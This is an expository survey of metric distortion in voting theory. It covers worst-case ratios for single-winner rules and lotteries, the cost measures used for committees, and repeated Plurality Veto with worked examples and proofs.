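# Choosing a committee from rankings when the distances behind them are unknown

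## Rankings, hidden distances and the worst-case ratio

Metric distortion measures how far a voting rule's outcome can fall short of the best one because voters report rankings and not the strength of their preferences. It comes from computational social choice, the part of voting theory that overlaps with computer science, and it treats an election as an approximation problem. Every voter is at some distance from every candidate, and the best outcome has the lowest total distance. The rule has to come close to that total using only each voter's ranking of the candidates.

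The costs are distances between voters and candidates, who are points in a common space. Each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. In politics, distance stands for disagreement on the issues, an idea long used in political science. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah (2020), in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture*, also give a more literal example, in which the voters are customers, the candidates are possible sites for a new facility, and the distance is the time or money each customer spends getting there.

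With k seats and m candidates, a rule must return a committee, which is a set of exactly k candidates. The single-winner case, k = 1, is the best understood, and many arguments about committees reuse its tools.

### A three-voter election

Voter 1 ranks a first, then b, then c. Voter 2 ranks b, c, a, and voter 3 ranks c, a, b. The ballots favour no candidate, since each has one first place, one second place and one last place. *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala, 2016) gives the following distances, which are consistent with these rankings.

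| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Voter 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Voter 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Every row agrees with that voter's ranking (voter 1 is equally far from all three candidates and could have listed them in any order). The total distance is 6 if a is elected and 2 if c is, but the ballots don't contain enough information to determine this. Moving every label one place round the cycle leaves the ballots unchanged, but the total is now 6 for b and 2 for a. So whichever candidate a deterministic rule elects, some set of distances that fits these ballots makes that candidate's total three times the lowest. Goel and colleagues add that no distances that fit these ballots give a ratio above three.

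### Profile, consistent metric, social cost, distortion

A profile is the collection of all n voters' rankings, and it is the rule's only input. A metric d assigns a distance to every pair of points. The distance is the same in both directions and satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Two different points may be at distance zero, so a voter and a candidate can share a location, though strictly this makes d a pseudometric. The metric is consistent with the profile if d(i,x) ≤ d(i,y) whenever voter i ranks x above y. A voter equally distant from two candidates may rank them in either order.

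The social cost of a candidate x is the total over all voters, SC(x) = Σᵢ d(i,x). Several papers use the average instead, which changes no ratio. The distortion of a rule f is then

distortion(f) = sup SC(f(σ)) / minₓ SC(x),

where the supremum runs over all profiles σ and all metrics consistent with σ. If the rule returns a lottery, a probability distribution from which somebody draws the winner, the numerator is the expected social cost.

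This definition takes the worst case twice, first over metrics and then over profiles, and the difference matters when judging a claimed guarantee. For a fixed profile, the supremum over metrics is the worst ratio a particular choice could have on those ballots. The distortion of the rule is the supremum of these ratios over all profiles. A rule with distortion 3 may therefore have a far better guarantee on the ballots actually cast. It may also have picked the best candidate, since the worst metric need not be the true one.

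The ratio needs a separate definition when the best candidate's total distance is zero. Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, counts it as 1 if the total distance for the rule's choice is also zero and as infinite otherwise. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, point out that adding the same small amount to every distance between distinct points keeps the metric valid and consistent with the rankings, and makes the optimum positive. Letting that amount shrink to zero shows that a rule with finite distortion must find an outcome with a total distance of zero whenever one exists. So to prove that a rule has no finite guarantee, it is enough to give one layout in which some outcome has a total distance of zero and the rule's choice does not.

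For committees the same definitions hold once somebody has decided what a committee costs a voter.

### The triangle inequality with four points

Social cost involves only distances between a voter and a candidate. It is convenient to have a triangle inequality that mentions no others, and for any voters i, j and any candidates x, y it reads

d(i,x) ≤ d(i,y) + d(j,y) + d(j,x).

The right-hand side is the length of a walk from i to y to j to x. Caragiannis, Shah and Voudouris, in *The Metric Distortion of Multiwinner Voting*, credit this form to Goel and colleagues and use it as the definition for committees.

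The four-point inequality loses nothing compared with the usual one, because any table of voter-to-candidate distances that satisfies it for every i, j, x and y can be completed to a metric. We can define each missing distance, between two voters or two candidates, as the length of the shortest route through the table. A route from a voter to a candidate alternates between voters and candidates, so it has an odd number of steps. If it has three or more, the inequality implies that the first three are together at least as long as the direct step from the starting voter to the candidate they reach. Replacing those three steps with the direct one therefore never lengthens the route. Repeating this leaves only the direct step from the voter to the final candidate, so no route is shorter than the table's entry for that pair, and the completed distances form a metric. To build a bad example for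 a voting rule, one can therefore write down n × m numbers and check the four-point inequality, without drawing the space.

### What the metric assumption rules out

Every profile is consistent with some metric. If all the entries in a table of distances lie between 1 and 3, the four-point inequality holds automatically, because its left side is at most 3 and its right side is at least 3. Any profile yields such a table if each voter is placed at distance 1 from her first choice, at distance 3 from her last, and at evenly spaced distances from the rest. *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences* (Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl, 2015), which founded the metric version of distortion, states the same conclusion. No set of ballots can therefore contradict the metric assumption, whereas some contradict the older assumption that opinions lie on a single left–right line and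 each voter prefers candidates closer to her own position, since that assumption excludes majority cycles like the one among the three voters above.

The ballots also give very little information about which candidate is best. For any candidate x, we can place each voter at distance 1 from x and from the candidates she ranks above x, and at distance 3 from those she ranks below x. These distances form a metric because they are all 1 or 3, and they are consistent with the rankings. The total distance from the n voters to x is n, and the total to any rival is greater unless every voter prefers that rival to x. *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (Frank, 2026) uses this metric to show that its analysis of a rule is tight. Anshelevich and colleagues observed in 2015 that rankings alone cannot exclude any candidate from being optimal, except one whom every voter places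 below the same rival. Since a rule that sees only rankings cannot always find the optimum, the remaining goal is to bound the ratio.

The assumption does restrict the intensity of preferences, which is easiest to see by comparison with the earlier model. Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006), in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, introduced distortion for voters who assign each candidate a utility, with no geometry connecting different voters' utilities. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2022), in *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting*, give a two-candidate example of what goes wrong. Of 100 voters, 50 prefer a and 50 prefer b. Each supporter of a gets utility 1 from a and 0 from b, while each supporter of b gets 0 from a and 100 from b. If the rule elects a, total utility is 50 when it could have been 5,000. The loss has no upper bound, because the 100 could be replaced by any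 larger number.

Now try to write that election in distances. Let each supporter of b stand at b, at distance 100 from a. For a supporter i of b and a supporter j of a, the four-point inequality gives

100 = d(i,a) ≤ d(i,b) + d(j,b) + d(j,a) = d(j,b) + d(j,a).

Voter j is at least as close to a as to b, so she is at least 50 away from b. In a metric, a voter who is nearly indifferent between two candidates who are far apart is far from both of them. The total for b is therefore at least 2,500, and the ratio can no longer grow without limit. The metric assumption puts all voters on one scale, so one voter's large stake sets a lower bound on the others' distances.

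Unrelated utilities have no such scale. As Shah explains, multiplying one voter's utilities by a constant leaves her ranking unchanged, so the ballots don't show how her utilities compare with anyone else's. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) states that without further assumptions no deterministic rule has bounded distortion, and with many voters the best lottery picks a candidate uniformly at random. The usual fix is to scale each voter's utilities to sum to 1, but even then the guarantees get worse as candidates are added. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, by Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, sketches the argument in the case of plurality, which elects the candidate with the most first places. With n voters and m candidates, the winner has at least n/m first places, and each of those voters has utility at least 1/m for her favourite, so the winner's total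 utility is at least n/m². No candidate's total can exceed n, so the ratio is at most m², which is 100 with ten candidates. No deterministic rule improves on the order m², but lotteries reduce it to the order √m. With distances, the best deterministic rule guarantees a ratio of at most 3 for any number of candidates.

How much to trust the smaller number depends on whether people's costs really share a common scale. In facility location they nearly do, since kilometres or minutes mean the same thing for every resident. For ideological distance, the common scale is a modelling choice. Goel and colleagues say that they assume different people's costs can be compared. Flanigan and colleagues object that real elections may, as in their example, include a group with far more at stake than the group that outvotes it, and that neither normalisation nor a metric is safe to rely on. They instead assume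 that voters give some weight to everyone's average utility when they rank, and show that the distortion of the Copeland rule (elect the candidate who wins the most pairwise majority contests) then does not grow with m.

Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) defend the metric model in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* by arguing that a rule must do well in every metric consistent with the rankings, so nobody has to believe in a particular one. This is a fair answer to doubts about which metric is right, but it doesn't help if the true costs fit no metric.

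### Sixty voters for a, forty for b

With two candidates, we can calculate the worst case exactly. Suppose 60 of 100 voters prefer a, 40 prefer b, and the candidates are 2 units apart.

Suppose the rule elects a. In the worst layout, the 40 supporters of b are at b, and the 60 supporters of a are halfway between the candidates, at distance 1 from each, where they are indifferent but may still vote for a. The voters' total distance is then 60 × 1 = 60 to b and 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140 to a, which gives a ratio of 140/60 = 7/3.

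If the rule elects b instead, the bad layout puts the 60 supporters of a at a and the 40 supporters of b halfway between a and b. The total distance to a is then 40, and the total distance to b is 40 + 120 = 160, four times as much. Following the majority gives the better guarantee, but its worst-case ratio is still well above 1.

No layout is worse than these. Let w be the number of voters who prefer the elected candidate a to the rival b. Each such voter i has d(i,a) ≤ d(i,b). For a voter j who prefers b, the four-point inequality gives

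d(j,a) ≤ d(j,b) + d(i,b) + d(i,a) ≤ d(j,b) + 2d(i,b).

This holds for every one of the w supporters i, so it holds with d(i,b) replaced by the supporters' average distance to b. Adding up over all voters yields

SC(a) ≤ (1 + 2(n−w)/w) × SC(b).

The bound, a lemma of Anshelevich and colleagues, is 7/3 at 60% support, 4 at 40% and 11/9 at 90%. It also holds for any pair of candidates in a larger field, so one can quickly check real ballots by finding the rival who does best against the winner head to head and reading off the ratio.

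At 50/50 the formula gives 3 for either candidate. A deterministic rule has to elect one of them, and in the matching layout the winner's total distance from the voters is three times the optimum, so no deterministic rule has distortion below 3. This ratio depends on measuring every voter's distance on the same scale. In the layout where a wins, the supporters of b stand at b and the supporters of a stand halfway between the candidates. If each unit of distance hurts the supporters of b ten times as much, the total for each pair of opposing voters is 20 + 1 for a and 1 for b. The ratio rises from 3 to 21 with the same ballots.

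A lottery can hedge between the two layouts. If it elects a with probability p in the 50/50 election, the expected ratio is 1 + 2p in one layout and 3 − 2p in the other. The larger of the two is smallest at p = 1/2, where both equal 2, so no lottery can guarantee an expected ratio below 2. In the 60/40 election, the best lottery elects a with probability 9/13, which keeps the expected ratio to at most 25/13, or about 1.92. The lottery improves only the expected ratio. Once the winner is drawn, the actual ratio can still be as high as 7/3 if the winner is a, or 4 if it is b.

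### Where the single-winner bounds stand

Familiar rules differ widely in their worst-case ratios. As few as n/m voters may prefer the plurality winner to the best candidate, and putting w = n/m into the formula gives 2m − 1, or 19 with ten candidates. Anshelevich and colleagues show that plurality can reach this ratio, and that the Borda count, which awards points by position on each ballot, has the same worst case. A candidate who beats every other by a majority has w ≥ n/2, so their total distance from the voters is at most three times the optimum, but such a candidate may not exist because majority preferences can form a cycle. When the Copeland winner loses to the optimal candidate, there is always a third candidate who loses to the Copeland winner and beats the optimal one. Applying the formula twice gives a bound of 3 × 3 = 9, and a more careful argument lowers it to 5, the exact worst-case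 ratio for Copeland.

Anshelevich and colleagues conjectured that some deterministic rule achieves 3, and Gkatzelis and colleagues proved it in 2020. They showed that every profile has a candidate a with the following property: one can match each voter i to a voter j, using every voter exactly once on each side, so that i likes a at least as much as j's own favourite. Write t for the favourite of j and o for the optimal candidate. Then

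d(i,a) ≤ d(i,t) ≤ d(i,o) + d(j,o) + d(j,t) ≤ d(i,o) + 2d(j,o).

The middle step uses the four-point inequality, and the last one holds because t is j's nearest candidate. Summing over the matched pairs gives SC(a) ≤ 3 SC(o). The hard part of their paper is proving that such a candidate always exists. Kizilkaya and Kempe later reached the same bound with Plurality Veto, a simpler rule in which voters take turns taking points away from candidates they dislike. The best worst-case ratio a deterministic rule can achieve is therefore exactly 3.

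The best worst-case ratio that a lottery can guarantee is still unknown. Electing the favourite of a randomly chosen voter achieves 3 − 2/n. Goel and colleagues conjectured that some lottery attains 2, the lower bound from the 50/50 election, but Charikar and Ramakrishnan disproved this in 2022 with elections that force a ratio of at least 2.1126. In August 2026, Frank and, independently, Ye (in *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion*) lowered the best upper bound from 2.753 to 2.5. Shah then lowered it to 2.1441, and Cai and colleagues to 2.1248. Seddighin and Seddighin's November 2026 paper still lists 2.1248 as the best known upper bound, about 0.012 above the lower bound.

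The rules behind the last two steps grew out of work on committees. In the simplest version, k candidates are drawn independently from a lottery, and the lottery is stable if no fixed challenger has a probability above 1/(k+1) of beating a random voter's favourite among them. Shah lets the number of draws vary at random, and Cai and colleagues generalise further. They also calculate that the best value their family of rules can reach is about 2.1247, so closing most of the remaining gap will require either a different kind of rule or a stronger lower bound.

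Some of these gains disappear under restrictions that an election organiser might well want. Goel and colleagues proved that a rule using only pairwise tallies (how many voters prefer x to y, for each pair) cannot get below 3, even with a lottery. Chan, Lin and Wang (2026) show in *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* that the best possible figure rises to 4 if the rule has only the majority winner of each pair and not the margin. An organiser may also be reluctant to give long-shot candidates a chance of winning. Seddighin and Seddighin show that a lottery over just two well-chosen candidates always guarantees a ratio below 3, but their proof gives only a tiny improvement, and no two-candidate lottery can guarantee better than 7/3. If half the voters rank the same candidate first, a lottery between that candidate and one other achieves 7/3.

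## Choosing what a committee costs a voter

With a single winner, a voter's cost is her distance to that winner. A committee of k members gives her k distances, and social cost and distortion are undefined until we choose how to combine them into one number. That choice depends on what the committee is for, so we can't make it from the ballots.

### Sum cost, q-cost and maximum cost

The sum cost of a committee is the total of a voter's distances to all its members. Some papers divide this by k to get the average, which changes no ratio. The sum suits a committee whose members all matter to every voter. Jerrett and Anshelevich (2025), in *Low Cost, Fair, and Representative Committees in a Metric Space*, argue that if council members have equal voting power, a voter should care equally about her distance to each of them. They argue the same for a city building a school, a post office and a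 library, since residents will use all three. Goel, Hulett and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Relating Metric Distortion and Fairness of Social Choice Rules*, also use the sum for public projects that serve a whole community.

The q-cost is the distance from a voter to her q-th nearest committee member. Caragiannis and colleagues brought it into metric distortion with two examples in mind. If a city builds several parks, a resident may use only the nearest, so q = 1. In a parliamentary election, a voter may regard one or a few of the elected members as her representatives, so q is small. Setting q = k gives the distance to the farthest member, which suits residents who need every facility within reach, or a voter who wants nobody on the committee to be far from her views.

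For a voter who identifies with three members, the q-cost with q = 3 is a slightly odd measure, because it doesn't fall when the nearest two move closer. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris, 2026) uses utilities instead of distances, and allows for such cases by adding up a voter's utilities for her best r members, or by giving less weight to members she values less. The total distance from a voter to her q nearest members is at least her q-cost and at most q times it. A rule with distortion δ for either of these costs therefore has distortion at most qδ for the other, so the simpler q-cost is enough to determine whether a finite guarantee is possible.

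A committee's overall cost also depends on how we combine the voters' costs. Social cost is the sum of all voters' costs, while maximum cost is the cost to the worst-off voter. Maximum cost can be used with any of the measures above, and it suits a service that nobody should be far from.

### Sixty voters at 0 and forty at 10

Suppose a committee has two seats. Sixty voters are at 0 on a line and forty are at 10. Candidate A1 is at 0, A2 at 1 and B at 10. The table gives each committee's total cost over the 100 voters, followed by the cost to the worst-off voter.

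| Committee | Sum cost | Nearest member (q = 1) | Farthest member (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A1, A2} | 820; worst 19 | 360; worst 9 | 460; worst 10 |
| {A1, B} | 1,000; worst 10 | 0; worst 0 | 1,000; worst 10 |
| {A2, B} | 1,020; worst 11 | 60; worst 1 | 960; worst 10 |

Under the sum cost, the majority takes both seats. A committee's total cost is the sum of its members' totals, which are 400 for A1, 420 for A2 and 600 for B. The best committee is therefore A1 and A2, the two candidates with the lowest totals, even though both appeal to the same sixty people. Caragiannis and colleagues call this the tyranny of the majority and give it as a second reason for using the q-cost. Jerrett and Anshelevich, who favour the sum, acknowledge this problem with an example in which 51% of the voters stand at one end of a line segment and 49% at the other, and the 51% get every seat.

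The nearest-member cost reverses the result, because {A1, B} gives everyone a member at her own position. The farthest-member cost does not reverse it, because each of the forty has a member 9 or 10 away whichever committee wins. The choice therefore mostly affects the cost to the sixty, which is lowest when B is left out. So the q-cost protects a minority only if q is small. Under the sum cost, judging committees by the worst-off voter's cost also helps B, since {A1, B} lowers the highest individual cost from 19 to 10.

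A committee can minimize the nearest-member cost without being proportional. In an example adapted from Jerrett and Anshelevich, 100 voters elect five of their own number. Ninety-six voters are at 0, and the other four are at 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The best committee for the nearest-member cost consists of one voter at 0 and the four outliers, and its total cost is zero. Any committee that gives the ninety-six their proportional share has a positive total, so its ratio to the optimum is infinite. For the sum cost, by contrast, Jerrett and Anshelevich prove that when voters elect from among themselves, there is always a committee that represents large groups proportionally (in a sense defined in a later section) and has a total cost at most twice the optimum.

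The two possible mistakes in the 60/40 example also differ greatly in size. Electing {A1, B} when the sum cost is right gives a total 22% above the minimum. Electing {A1, A2} when the nearest-member cost is right gives a total of 360, when the minimum is zero.

### From a ranking of candidates to a ranking of committees

Voters rank candidates, but the rule chooses a committee, so it helps to know which of two committees each voter prefers. Under the q-cost, her ballot is enough to determine this. Let x and y be voter i's q-th favourite members of committees X and Y. These are also her q-th nearest members, so her q-costs for X and Y are d(i,x) and d(i,y). If she ranks x above y, then d(i,x) ≤ d(i,y) in every consistent metric, so her q-cost for X is at most her q-cost for Y. If x and y are the same candidate, the two q-costs are equal.

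Suppose a voter ranks w first, then x, y and z, and is choosing between the committees {w, z} and {x, y}. If q = 1, she compares w with x and prefers {w, z}, but if q = 2, she compares z with y and prefers {x, y}.

Under the sum cost, the same ballot doesn't determine whether {w, z} or {x, y} costs the voter less. If her distances to w, x, y and z are 1, 1, 1 and 3, then {w, z} costs her 4 and {x, y} costs her 2. If they are 1, 3, 3 and 3, the costs are 4 and 6. The other voters' ballots can't rule out either case, since distances between 1 and 3 always form a metric and can fit any rankings. A ballot does determine the comparison when the voter's favourite member of one committee ranks at least as high as her favourite member of the other, and likewise for her second favourite and so on. This always happens in the 60/40 example, because any two of the three committees share a member.

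Under the q-cost, a rule can treat whole committees as candidates and apply single-winner methods to them. Under the sum cost, a rule can't compare committees voter by voter, but it doesn't need to, because a committee's total cost is the sum of its members' separate totals.

The distortion these approaches can guarantee depends heavily on the cost. A distortion of 3 is possible for the sum cost and for the q-cost with q above k/2, but no constant is possible for q up to k/2, and no finite bound for q up to k/3. The difference remains in simpler elections. In *Metric Distortion in Peer Selection*, Cembrano and Shahkarami (2025) study voters who stand on a line and elect k of themselves. Electing the k people in the middle has distortion at most 2 for the sum cost, but no rule has constant distortion for the q-cost when q is at most k/2.

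### One committee for several objectives

A designer who can't decide between these costs may want a committee that does well on several of them. Han and Anshelevich (2025), in *Compatibility of Max and Sum Objectives for Committee Selection and k-Facility Location*, study this for the sum cost and the farthest-member cost, each either added over all voters or taken for the worst-off voter. They assume that the distances are known, so their factors measure only the conflict between objectives and not the loss from having only rankings.

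Their simplest result is that the committee O with the lowest total sum cost is within a factor of 3 of the optimum on each of the other three objectives. For the farthest-member cost, the argument takes a few lines. Let A be any other committee, and let a be the member of A with the largest total distance from the voters, SC(a). Since O consists of the k candidates with the lowest totals, every member o of O has SC(o) ≤ SC(a). Now let o be voter i's farthest member of O. For any voter j,

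d(i,o) ≤ d(i,a) + d(j,a) + d(j,o),

and averaging over all n voters j gives

d(i,o) ≤ d(i,a) + SC(a)/n + SC(o)/n ≤ d(i,a) + 2 SC(a)/n.

No voter's distance to a exceeds her farthest-member cost for A. So voter i's cost for O is at most her cost for A plus twice the average voter's cost for A. Summing this bound over the voters gives a factor of 3 for the total cost, and applying it to the worst-off voter gives the same factor for the maximum cost. A similar averaging argument applies to the worst-off voter under the sum cost.

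Better factors are possible for some pairs of objectives. Suppose we fix either the sum cost or the farthest-member cost, and want a committee that keeps both the total cost and the worst-off voter's cost low. If the best committee for the worst-off voter has x times the lowest possible total, then the committee with the lowest total has a worst-off voter whose cost is at most 2 + 1/x times the lowest possible. One of these two committees is therefore within a factor of x or 2 + 1/x, whichever is smaller, of the best on both objectives. That factor is never more than 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

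With two seats and the sum cost, this factor is the best possible. For example, suppose one voter is at 0, a large crowd is at 1, and the candidates are at 0, 1 and 1.41. Electing the candidates at 0 and 1 gives every voter a cost of 1. Electing those at 1 and 1.41 gives each member of the crowd a cost of only 0.41 but gives the lone voter a cost of 2.41. The remaining committee gives every voter a cost of 1.41. Every committee therefore makes either the total cost or the worst-off voter's cost at least about 2.41 times its minimum. With three or more seats, Han and Anshelevich reduce the factor to 2.29 by combining members of the two optimal committees, and show that no factor below about 2.22 is possible. For the farthest-member cost, 2.41 remains the best possible factor for larger committees.

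Suppose instead that the designer wants the lowest total but is unsure whether to use the sum cost or the farthest-member cost. A voter's sum cost is between one and k times her farthest-member cost, so the best committee for one of these costs is within a factor of √k of optimal on the other. This factor is 1.41 with two seats and 2 with four. If the designer cares about the worst-off voter rather than the total, a factor of 2 is enough for any number of seats.

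Some voters may care about their average distance to the members and others about the distance to their farthest member. *Strategyproof Facility Location and Committee Selection with Mixed Max and Sum Agent Types* (Gruszecki and Anshelevich, 2026) studies this case when the designer doesn't know which voters are which. For any mix of voters, the committee with the smallest total distance between voters and members has a cost at most 3 − 2/k times the optimum, where k is the number of seats. This factor is 2 with two seats and 2.6 with five. If the designer knows what fraction of voters care about the farthest member, choosing between this committee and the one that would be best if every voter did lowers the factors to 1.73 and 2.43.

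None of these results cover the nearest-member cost, because under it there may be no committee that is close to the best on both the total cost and the worst individual cost. Suppose there are 10,000 voters at 0, 10,000 at 1 and one at 101, with a candidate at each position and two seats to fill. Electing the candidates at 0 and 1 gives a total cost of 100, all of it from the voter at 101. Either of the other committees reduces the worst individual cost from 100 to 1 but raises the total to 10,000. Every committee is therefore 100 times worse than the best on one of the two objectives. This factor can be made arbitrarily large by adding voters at 0 and 1 and moving the third voter and candidate farther away.

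### Choosing without the distances

Han and Anshelevich's argument also works when the rule has only rankings, but it gives a larger factor. Suppose a rule fills the seats one at a time, and each new member's total distance, SC, is at most three times the lowest among the candidates still available. Until the last seat is filled, at least one member of any rival committee A is still available, so every member w of the elected committee has SC(w) ≤ 3 SC(a) for some a in A. With this bound, the averaging step gives a factor of 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 instead of 3. A committee chosen this way for its sum cost is therefore also within a factor of 5 of the best on the total farthest-member cost, and for the worst-off voter under either cost. For the worst-off voter under the sum cost, this agrees with a more general theorem in Goel and colleagues' 2018 paper, by which a committee's guarantee for the worst-off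 voters is at most its distortion for the total plus 2.

If a designer wrongly picks the sum cost, the resulting rule still guarantees a distortion of 5 for the farthest-member cost, but a rule designed for that cost can guarantee 3. In an appendix, Han and Anshelevich obtain a distortion of 3 by running a single-winner rule on the voters' favourite committees, and they list the sum among the costs this covers. However, the method requires each voter's preferences among those committees. Rankings of candidates determine these preferences for the farthest-member cost, but for the sum cost the voters would have to rank the committees themselves.

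A designer can't hedge in this way between the sum and the nearest member, as the 360 against zero in the 60/40 example shows. The designer doesn't need to know whether voters care about the whole committee on average or about its most distant member, but does have to decide whether one nearby member is enough for a voter when the rest are far away.

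## When the cost is the sum of distances: filling the seats one at a time

The best committee under the sum cost consists of the k candidates with the lowest total distances, so a good single-winner rule is enough to fill the seats one at a time. The procedure applies the rule to the ballots, seats the winner, removes that candidate from every ballot, and repeats until k candidates have seats. Goel, Hulett and Krishnaswamy proved in 2018 that the committee's distortion is no higher than that of the single-winner rule.

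### Why the guarantee carries over

Number the candidates o₁, o₂, o₃ and so on, from the lowest total to the highest, so that the best committee O is {o₁, …, oₖ}. Let δ be the distortion of the single-winner rule and let sᵢ be the candidate it elects in round i. Only i − 1 candidates have left the ballots by then, so at least one of o₁, …, oᵢ remains, and the cheapest remaining candidate has a total of at most SC(oᵢ). The shortened ballots still agree with the same distances. The single-winner guarantee therefore gives

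SC(sᵢ) ≤ δ × SC(oᵢ),

and adding up the k rounds gives a total of at most δ × SC(O).

The proof bounds each seat separately, so the total distance for the first j members is also at most δ times that of the best committee of size j. An organisation can therefore add a seat later without unseating anyone or losing the guarantee. The argument also works for lotteries, because the bound on each round's expected total holds whatever the earlier draws were. Repeating the best known single-winner lottery keeps the committee's expected total at most 2.1248 times the optimum.

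Running the rule once and seating both the winner and the runner-up saves work, but it can produce a much worse committee. Suppose 99 voters and two candidates, a and a′, are at 0, and one voter and candidate b are at 1. All 99 voters rank a first and a′ second. An elimination rule that starts by eliminating every candidate whom no voter ranks first removes a′, so b finishes second. The committee {a, b} has a total distance of 1 + 99 = 100, while {a, a′} has a total distance of 2. If we instead remove a from the ballots and run the rule again, a′ has 99 first places and takes the second seat.

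### Plurality Veto

How well the reduction works depends on the single-winner rule it uses. Plurality Veto, from Kizilkaya and Kempe's 2022 paper, achieves the optimal factor of 3 and is simple enough to run by hand.

Each candidate starts with one point for every voter who ranks them first, so n voters give n points in all. The voters then take turns, and each removes one point from the candidate she likes least among those who still have points. After n turns no points are left, and the candidate who lost the last one wins.

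To see why the distortion is 3, let s be the winner. Since s still had a point at every veto, each voter i took a point from a candidate she likes no better than s. Every candidate lost exactly as many points as they had first places, so we can match each voter i to a voter j whose favourite is the candidate i vetoed, using every voter once on each side. The proof by Gkatzelis and colleagues uses this matching to show that SC(s) ≤ 3 SC(o) for every candidate o. The procedure always ends with such a winner, so no separate proof of existence is needed.

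Suppose an election has five voters and two seats. Voters 1 and 2 rank a, b, c, d. Voter 3 ranks b, a, c, d. Voter 4 ranks c, d, b, a, and voter 5 ranks d, c, b, a. The voters veto in order from 1 to 5.

| Step | Loses a point | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Voter 1 | d | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | c | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Voter 4 | a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
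| Voter 5 | b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Candidate b takes the first seat, although a has more first places. With b struck from the ballots, a has three points and c and d have one each. Voter 1 vetoes d, voter 2 vetoes c, and the other three have only a left to veto. The committee is {a, b}, so both seats go to candidates preferred by the same three voters.

On these ballots the guarantee is better than 3. Three of the five voters prefer each elected candidate to each loser, so by the formula 1 + 2(n−w)/w neither elected candidate's total is more than 7/3 of a loser's. Any better committee would replace elected candidates with losers, so the elected committee's total is also at most 7/3 of the best committee's. The ratio is exactly 7/3 when a and b are at 0, c and d at 2, voters 1 to 3 at 1, and voters 4 and 5 at 2, because a and b then have totals of 7 each, and c and d have totals of 3 each.

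The order of the vetoes can change the result. In the three-voter cycle from the first section, the order 1, 2, 3 elects b and the order 2, 3, 1 elects c. The factor of 3 holds for any order, but an organiser should fix the order before seeing the ballots.

### When most candidates win a seat

Repeated Plurality Veto does better than 3 if more than half the candidates get seats. To show this, we go back to the matching. Let voter i be matched to voter j, whose favourite among the remaining candidates is t. For any candidate z, including one who already has a seat,

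d(i,s) ≤ d(i,t) ≤ d(i,z) + d(j,z) + d(j,t).

Voter j is at least as close to t as to any other remaining candidate x. Replacing d(j,t) with d(j,x) and adding up over all the voters gives

SC(s) ≤ SC(x) + 2 SC(z).

Now suppose the elected committee S and the best committee O differ in r members. Pair each member of S outside O with a member of O who never won a seat. That member was on the ballot in every round, so we can use them as x. Taking z = o₁, the cheapest candidate of all, shows that each pair adds at most 2 SC(o₁) to the total. Since SC(o₁) is at most SC(O)/k,

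SC(S) ≤ (1 + 2r/k) × SC(O).

The number r can't exceed k, which gives the familiar factor of 3. It also can't exceed m − k, the number of candidates outside O, so the factor is at most 1 + 2(m−k)/k. With ten candidates, this bound is 2.33 for six seats and 1.22 for nine.

Two papers disagree about which cost Chen, Li and Wang (2020) used for k = m − 1, where the rule only has to choose one candidate to leave out. *On the Distortion of Committee Election with 1-Euclidean Preferences* (Fotakis, Gourvès and Patsilinakos, 2024) describes the cost as the sum of distances and credits the 2020 work with rules that achieve the best possible distortion. *Distortion of Multi-Winner Elections on the Line Metric* (Babashah, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) describes the cost as a voter's distance to her nearest elected candidate, with ballots that name only a favourite and a tight bound of 3. With full rankings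 and the sum cost, 3 can't be the best possible figure for k = m − 1 unless there are only two candidates, because Repeated Plurality Veto guarantees 1 + 2/k, which is 2 for two seats and three candidates.

The three-voter cycle gives a lower bound for that smallest case. Whichever candidate a rule leaves out, some distances consistent with the rankings give that candidate a total of 2 and the other two totals of 4 and 6. The rule's committee then has a total of 10, while the best committee has a total of 6, so no deterministic rule has distortion below 5/3.

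### What no rule can beat

For committees with at most half the candidates, the best general upper bound here is still 3. The lower bounds are smaller and depend on k.

For two seats, replace each candidate in the three-voter cycle with a pair at the same point. If a rule seats both members of one pair, some distances consistent with the rankings make the committee's total three times the optimum. If it seats one member from each of two pairs, we can label the points so that their totals are 6 and 4. The committee's total is then 10, while the best committee's is 2 + 2 = 4, so the ratio is 2.5. With two seats and at least six candidates, the best achievable distortion is therefore between 2.5 and 3.

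For larger committees, Babashah and colleagues place at least k candidates at −1 and the same number at 1, and split the voters into two groups that prefer opposite ends. If k is odd and the groups are equal, one end gets at least (k+1)/2 seats. The voters who prefer the other end could all be located there, with everyone else at 0. Each candidate at the over-represented end then has three times the total distance of a candidate at the other end, so the ratio is at least 2 + 1/k. If k is even, splitting the seats equally between the ends would limit the ratio to 2 for equal groups, so they make the groups slightly unequal and obtain a bound of 1 + √(1 + 2/k). These lower bounds also apply to general metrics, which include the line.

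Both formulas approach 2 as k grows, but the single-winner lottery bound of 2.1126 is stronger from nine seats upwards. It carries over to committees if we start with an election that is hard for lotteries and replace each candidate with k identical ones. The best committee then consists of k copies of the best candidate, and any other committee has the same ratio as a lottery that gives each original candidate a chance proportional to the number of seats their copies fill. So for every k there are elections that force a ratio of about 2.11.

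The reduction shows that the best committee distortion is no higher than the best single-winner distortion. Fotakis and colleagues state that Goel, Hulett and Krishnaswamy proved the two equal, but equality fails when more than half the candidates win seats. For smaller committees with at least two seats, the bounds above don't settle whether the two are equal.

### A committee as a lottery with equal chances

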